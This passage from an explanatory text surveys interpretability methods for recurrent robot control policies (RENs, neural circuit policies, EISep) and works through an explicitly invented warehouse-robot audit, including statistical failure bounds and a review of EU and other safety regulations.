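In simulations, requiring stability reduced performance only a little. One task was to balance a pole on a cart when the pole's mass could be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.35 kilograms. The Youla-REN performed almost as well as the best time-invariant linear controller that was given the mass. An LSTM added to the same base controller did well for most masses but became unstable with light poles and in runs longer than those in training. LSTMs without a base controller sometimes reached a similar final score after much more training, but the best of them also became unstable in longer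 runs.

Barbara and colleagues' three tasks each had known equations and two to four state variables. A designer who has no stabilising controller or accurate observer for a robot can't use the method. Large RENs can also be slow because they solve an equation at every step, and RENs don't easily accommodate the convolutional layers common in vision.

Contraction also prevents the network from holding a decision indefinitely, because hidden states that encode different decisions would have to stay apart, and contraction makes them converge. The Khepera controller's wide hysteresis, which gets the robot out of corners, would be impossible inside a contracting network. A designer who needs that kind of memory has to put it elsewhere in the system.

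A certificate limits a policy's behaviour without identifying the mechanism that produces it. The bound of 0.9 proved above for a single neuron holds for self-connections of 0.9, 0 and −0.9. The neuron smooths gradually at 0.9, has no memory at 0, and alternates as it settles at −0.9. Barbara and colleagues evaluated their policies by cost and stability, and nothing in the construction of a REN makes its hidden state easier for a person to interpret.

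### Small circuits borrowed from a worm

One way to build a policy whose mechanism people can follow is to use very few neurons. In *Neuronal Circuit Policies*, Lechner, Hasani and Grosu (2018) used the circuit that makes the worm *C. elegans* move forwards or backwards when someone taps its dish. They kept the circuit's wiring and set the properties of the neurons and synapses by random search. The resulting policies balanced a pendulum, drove an underpowered car up a hill and parked a real rover. Lechner and colleagues claimed that the policies performed as well as deep networks and that people can interpret their dynamics cell by cell.

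A follow-up by Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2018), *Can a Compact Neuronal Circuit Policy be Re-purposed*, compared the worm circuit of 11 neurons and 28 synapses with other policies. The circuit scored slightly lower than an ordinary network trained with PPO, with 1,168.5 against 1,187.4 on the pendulum task and 91.5 against 94.6 on the car task. However, its pendulum score apparently leaves out failed training runs. When a comparison with randomly wired circuits included those runs, the worm circuit averaged 866.4 and the random ones 138.1.

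The circuit has only a few inputs, so the policy for a simulated running robot with 17 sensor values needed an extra layer to reduce them to two numbers. Any explanation of that policy must also cover this layer. To interpret the neurons, Hasani and colleagues related each one's activity to that of the motor neurons and classed its contribution as positive or negative. This is a reasonable way to form hypotheses, but testing them would require interventions.

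In 2020, *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy*, by Lechner, Hasani and colleagues, put the claim of auditability in its title. The newer neural circuit policies (NCPs) have four sparsely connected layers, for sensors, intermediate neurons, commands and motors. Each neuron's state x follows

dx/dt = −(1/τ + f) x + f A

where τ and A are constants and f depends on the input and the current state. While f stays constant, the time constant is 1/(1/τ + f). With τ = 1 second, raising f from 0 to 4 shortens it from 1 second to 0.2 seconds. An auditor can therefore calculate how quickly each neuron responds under given conditions, which is harder to read from the gates of an LSTM. The time constant of the whole network still depends on the connections between neurons.

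### Matching neurons to decision trees

*Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) tries to measure whether NCPs really are more interpretable. For each neuron, it trains a decision tree to predict the neuron's activity from the robot's current state. Each path through the tree is a rule, such as "the pole leans right and is swinging left". A neuron scores well if its activity carries much more information about one rule than any other neuron's activity does. The paper calls this difference the mutual information gap.

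NCPs had a larger gap than LSTMs in both image-based driving (0.39 against 0.20) and running (0.22 against 0.15). In the running task, one NCP neuron followed the phases of the gait, and another was most active when the robot was about to trip or flip over. NCPs also had the highest average return in running, 5,823 against 4,123 for LSTMs, and both types drove without crashing. On a pendulum task, NCPs averaged −557 and LSTMs −468, but training stopped once a policy reached −500, so these scores are weak evidence of how well either could perform with more training.

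The rules themselves are less convincing. When a classifier inferred the current rule from a neuron's activity, 24 to 62 per cent of the rule's conditions were true, depending on the network and task. If each condition were equally likely to be true or false, guessing would give about 50 per cent.

Wang and colleagues conclude that policies with more clearly separated neurons are easier for humans to interpret, but they didn't test this on people. They measured the number and length of the rules and the number of new concepts in them, because an earlier study had linked these measures to how quickly people understood an explanation and how satisfied they were with it. In driving, the correlations between the information gap and these measures ranged from 0.66 to 0.77. With only six networks, a correlation of 0.77 or higher would arise by chance about one time in 20.

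A direct test would show people the activity of an NCP's neurons and ask them what the robot will do next. A second group would see the neurons of an LSTM that performs equally well, and a third would see only the sensor readings. If the NCP group doesn't predict better than the sensor group, reading the neurons hasn't helped.

The trees also use only information from the current moment, which is a serious limitation for policies with memory. In the earlier example of a cart that remembers a flash of light, nothing in the cart's current surroundings would predict the activity of the neuron that stores the flash, so the method would give a low score to the neuron that matters most at the junction, even though its function is simple to describe.

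### Separating excitation from inhibition

*Leveraging Dale's Principle as an Inductive Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) describes a constraint that applies to networks of any size. Under Dale's principle, a biological neuron either excites all the neurons it connects to or inhibits them all. The paper's network, EISep, learns one sign for each neuron and applies it to all of that neuron's outgoing recurrent weights. In a simple choice task, the network formed two groups of neurons that excited themselves and inhibited each other, much like the Khepera's two output neurons.

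They also trained agents with an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward during training. The table gives the average return for each combination with its best learning rates.

| Networks with the sign constraint | Lunar Lander | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 19.9 | 1,687 |
| Actor | 10.1 | 2,020 |
| Critic | 102.6 | 4,332 |
| Both | 133.9 | 3,871 |

Most of the improvement comes from constraining the critic, which the agent doesn't need after training. Constraining only the actor, which is the policy an auditor would examine, lowered the return on Lunar Lander. On HalfCheetah, constraining both lowered the return by about 11 per cent compared with constraining the critic alone. The constraint may therefore help mainly by making training more stable.

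To see what the hidden states represent, Wang and colleagues divided the lander's flight into phases such as braking, levelling and preparing to touch down. Separately, they fitted a statistical model that sorted the hidden states into five groups. The groups matched the phases much better in EISep than in an ordinary recurrent network, whose activity repeated about every four steps.

The comparison that makes EISep's hidden states look easier to follow isn't fair, because the ordinary agent tended to hover near the ground and rarely reached the landing phases. With the learning rates used in this comparison, the ordinary agent averaged −6 and EISep averaged 45, while a score of 200 normally counts as solving the task. The phase definitions also use the lander's state and, in some cases, the action the network has just chosen, so even a network without memory could have activity that matches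 the phases.

Feeding both networks the same recorded flights would remove the difference in behaviour. Adding a network without memory would show how much of the match comes from the current observation. Wang and colleagues interpret the four-step rhythm as a collapse onto a limit cycle, but the rhythm could come from outside the network, as it could with the maze agents.

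## Carrying out an audit and judging its result

An auditor usually starts from someone else's claim about a policy, often a single vague sentence. The audit described here and all its numbers are invented. A supplier says that its warehouse robot ignores brief false obstacle readings because the robot's network filters them out.

The robot drives at 1.5 metres a second and scans the floor ahead with a laser 20 times a second. Dust and shiny packaging sometimes make the scanner report an obstacle that isn't there. Driver software passes each scan to a recurrent policy, which sets the robot's speed.

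### Stating the claim so that it can fail

The supplier's sentence contains a claim about behaviour, one about location and one about cause. The auditor writes down what would count against each of them before collecting any data:

| Point | Claim | The claim fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | The robot doesn't brake for a false reading of one or two scans, but does brake within 0.3 seconds when a real obstacle appears | The robot gets any of 300 runs of either kind wrong |
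| Location | False readings reach the network, which keeps them from affecting its speed command | Fewer than 90 per cent reach the network, or its output brakes for them |
| Cause | A slow direction in the hidden state does the filtering | Speeding up that direction makes the robot brake for two-scan false readings in fewer than 90 of 100 simulated runs, or random changes of the same size do so in more than 10 |

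The behaviour test includes real obstacles because a robot that ignored its scanner would never brake for a false reading, and so would pass a test without them. Fixing the thresholds in advance stops the auditor from deciding later that a three-scan failure wasn't "brief".

The auditor draws speeds, loads and locations at random from the supplier's operating logs, so the tests resemble normal use. The logs also contain 1,000 false readings checked against video. Of these, 900 lasted one scan and 100 lasted two.

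### Running the cheapest tests first

The auditor first compares the scanner's raw output with the network's input, because this takes little effort. None of the 900 false readings that lasted one scan reached the network. The driver software contains a median filter, which outputs the middle value of the last three scans and so removes any reading that appears only once. Two-scan readings pass through intact, one scan late. Only 10 per cent of the false readings reach the network, so the location claim has already failed.

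Next, the auditor replays recorded observations to the network offline and inserts false readings at its input. The network doesn't brake when a false reading lasts one or two scans, but it does brake for a lasting obstacle. It could therefore filter both kinds of false reading, although in normal use the driver removes the one-scan readings before they reach it. A frequency-response test would also show smoothing, but short pulses test the claim more directly.

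To test the cause, the auditor computes the Jacobian and finds an eigenvalue of 0.8 along a direction that responds to obstacles. This suggests a simple model:

x(t+1) = 0.8 x(t) + 0.2 u(t)

Here u is 1 while the network receives an obstacle reading and 0 otherwise. The robot brakes once x exceeds 0.5. After one, two, three and four scans, x is 0.20, 0.36, 0.49 and 0.59, so the robot should brake at the fourth.

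In a simulator, the auditor then intervenes on the hidden state so that 0.8 becomes 0.6 and 0.2 becomes 0.4. A lasting obstacle still raises x to 1, but two scans now raise it to 0.64, so the robot should brake for a two-scan false reading. A one-scan false reading inserted after the driver should still not make it brake, because x reaches only 0.40. The robot brakes in 96 of 100 two-scan runs and in none of 100 one-scan runs. With random changes of the same size instead, it brakes in 3 of 100 two-scan runs.

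The auditor does the physical runs last because they cost the most. The auditor injects 300 false readings into the scanner's raw signal, and the robot never brakes for them. It brakes for all 300 foam obstacles, each time within 0.25 seconds. The robot travels up to 38 centimetres in that time, and filtering accounts for about 30 of those.

### How much 300 clean runs show

If a robot fails each independent run with probability p, the chance of no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result, at 95 per cent confidence, satisfies

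(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This gives p ≈ 3/n, so 300 runs without a failure support a bound of 1 per cent. One failure in those runs would raise the bound to about 1.6 per cent.

A bound of 1 per cent may be enough for some purposes but not others. If the robot meets 200 false readings a day, the bound means it will stop needlessly at most about twice a day on average. For real obstacles, the same bound means the robot could miss up to one in every 100, which is unacceptable if people share the aisles. Showing that the robot misses fewer than one in a million would take three million runs without a miss.

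The formula also assumes that the runs are independent. If the auditor runs each of 30 situations ten times and the robot does the same thing on every repeat, as it will in a deterministic simulation with the same random seed, only 30 of the runs count and the bound is 10 per cent.

The bound applies only to the mix of conditions the auditor tested. If the 300 runs cover six floor types equally, the 50 runs on each type support a looser bound of 6 per cent for that type. The runs support no bound for floor types the auditor did not test.

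The runs also provide no evidence about the next network that the supplier trains. All 300 tested the same weights, so the sample size is one for any claim about the training procedure. The comparisons of thousands of trained networks showed that networks with equally good scores can work in different ways. To claim that at most 10 per cent of newly trained networks would fail the audit, the supplier would need about 30 separately trained networks that all pass.

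### The verdict

The auditor reports each point separately:

- **Behaviour:** supported for isolated false readings of one or two scans, with a failure rate below 1 per cent under the tested conditions. The same bound holds for real obstacles, but is too weak to show that the robot is safe around people.
- **Location:** rejected as stated. The driver removes the one-scan readings, which are 90 per cent of the total, and the network filters the rest.
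- **Cause:** supported for two-scan readings in the simulator. The auditor didn't repeat the intervention on the physical robot.

The location matters even though the robot ignores the false readings either way, because an auditor who knows about the median filter can find a dangerous case. Suppose a thin pole reflects the laser so poorly that only every third scan detects it. Any three successive scans then contain only one detection, so the median filter removes every detection and the robot drives into the pole.

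Removing the driver's filter wouldn't solve the problem, because with one detection in every three scans, x peaks at 0.41, still below the braking threshold. The auditor confirms both predictions with a foam pole and reports the hazard, although the supplier's claim doesn't cover it.

### What each level of access allows

This auditor could record every signal and edit the network. Many auditors will have less access, which limits what they can conclude:

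| Access | Tests it allows | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour only | Runs with false readings and real obstacles | Whether the robot ignores false readings, with a bound on its failure rate |
| Signals between components | Comparing raw scans, network input and network output | Whether the driver, the network or later software removes them |
| Activations, read-only | Probes, recorded hidden states | Which internal activity accompanies the filtering |
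| Weights | Fixed-point searches, offline interventions, some proofs | Which internal changes alter the network's output |
| Weights and a simulator | Interventions in closed loop | What causes the simulated robot's behaviour |

An auditor who can only watch the robot should mark location and cause as "not tested". If the supplier won't share the weights, it could run the interventions itself on inputs the auditor chooses, but the auditor would then have to trust the supplier's results.

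### Changes that void the result

Fine-tuning voids the result, even if the new training concerns something unrelated, such as docking at a charger, because it can change the weights that do the filtering. Compressing the weights to save memory can also affect whether the result holds. After three scans, x is 0.49, close enough to the braking threshold that a slight shift could make the robot brake one scan earlier.

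Changing the control frequency changes the filter even if the weights stay the same. The eigenvalue of 0.8 applies to each step, so doubling the frequency from 20 to 40 scans a second halves the filter's time constant from 0.22 to 0.11 seconds. A reflection that lasts 0.1 seconds then covers four scans instead of two. Four scans take x to 0.59, so the robot would brake for a reflection that it used to ignore.

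A new sensor may produce longer false readings, or several in quick succession. New driver software may lack the median filter. Heavier loads or worn brakes affect the stopping distance but not the network, so the auditor could keep the offline results and would only have to repeat the physical runs.

To detect such changes, the auditor should record a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint) of the weights and the driver software. Anyone can then check whether a robot in the warehouse has the audited version.

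### What the rules ask for

None of the main assurance rules for robots and autonomous vehicles appears to require evidence of a policy's internal mechanism, though some come close.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), will apply to robots like this one from 20 January 2027. Errors in a machine's control logic must not create hazards. An autonomous mobile machine must work in a protected enclosure, detect nearby people and obstacles, or both, depending on the risk. The manufacturer must document its test results. If safety depends on sensor data, it must also describe the system's capabilities, limitations, development and validation, where appropriate.

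Authorities can request the source code or programming logic of safety software if they need it to check compliance. But the regulation defines source code as something humans can understand, and a list of trained weights hardly fits that definition. Machines with "self-evolving behaviour" must allow data on safety-related decisions to be recorded. Where relevant, they must also communicate their planned actions and the reasons for them to operators. A log of scans and stops, and a message such as "stopping for obstacle", could plausibly meet these two requirements without analysis of the network.

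According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, an outside body must assess safety components with self-evolving behaviour based on machine learning. The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving behaviour". Cristal Standards (2025), a standards vendor, points out that the term might cover only systems that keep learning after deployment, or also those trained only before it. The warehouse robot's network was trained before deployment, so it isn't clear whether the rule applies. If it does, the outside body examines the documents and tests a sample machine, and its certificate lasts at most five years.

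The regulation's definition of a "substantial modification" is much narrower than the list of changes that void an audit. It covers only changes that the manufacturer didn't plan and that create or increase a risk requiring new protective measures. A planned move to 40 scans a second wouldn't count, even though it would change what the robot ignores. The requirement that a machine identify its installed safety software is more useful to an auditor, who can compare that software with the audited version.

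In July 2026, the European Union changed the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, so that most of the duties for high-risk systems will no longer apply directly to machines. The European Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The Act's duties address risks such as unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness and lack of transparency. As adopted in 2024, they require developers to test systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set in advance, much as in the invented audit, and to make systems transparent enough for users to interpret their output. They don't require developers to show which part of a network produces that output.

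UL 4600 is a safety standard for autonomous vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision. The developer writes a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the product is safe for a particular use (UL Standards & Engagement, *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600*, 2023). The standard doesn't prescribe a technology. Its published scope includes misleading sensor data, inaccurate simulation models and software updates, all of which matter in the warehouse audit (UL, 2023). The scope doesn't mention internal mechanisms, but if a safety case relied on the claim that "the network filters false readings", an assessor could reasonably ask for evidence of it.

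The July 2026 amendments extend the range of new EU aviation rules that must take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account. The 2024 guidance on machine learning from EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, includes objectives for explainability, which it describes as giving people understandable information on how an application produces its results. Of these texts, the guidance is probably the closest to a request for a mechanism, but an applicant could explain the results by how outputs vary with inputs, without identifying anything inside the network.

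The rules may still change a good deal. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) concludes that safety-critical machine learning needs new standards, regulations and testing methods.

### Is testing the behaviour enough?

The best argument for testing only behaviour is that a robot hurts people through what it does, whatever happens inside it. Behavioural tests work on any policy, don't require suppliers to reveal trade secrets, and let buyers compare suppliers. If a separate safety device cuts the motors before a collision, testing that device thoroughly may be a better use of money than studying the network.

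Mechanistic evidence can also give false confidence. In the vision-language-action model π0.5, some internal features predicted the arm's movements accurately, but strengthening them moved the arm in the opposite direction. A requirement to explain every policy could encourage suppliers to produce plausible explanations that nobody tests.

Mechanistic evidence is most worth adding for failures that are rare or that nobody has thought to test. No supplier will place three million obstacles in front of a robot, and 300 runs with solid obstacles would never reveal the thin-pole problem. An experienced tester might have tried a pole, but the auditor who knew about the median filter could work out which poles the robot would miss. Mechanistic evidence also shows which tests to repeat after a change, so the supplier doesn't have to repeat the whole audit.

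But a mechanism that explains 300 successes doesn't by itself lower the 1 per cent bound, because the robot may also fail in ways unrelated to that mechanism. A formal certificate can rule out some failures, though only where reliable equations exist for the robot and its surroundings.

Requiring mechanistic evidence from every supplier would be hard to justify without knowing how often it reveals faults that behavioural tests miss. A study could measure this by giving two teams the same budget and the same robots, some with planted faults, and letting only one team look inside the networks. Even without that comparison, a supplier who cites a mechanism as a reason to trust its robot should have to provide evidence for that mechanism.
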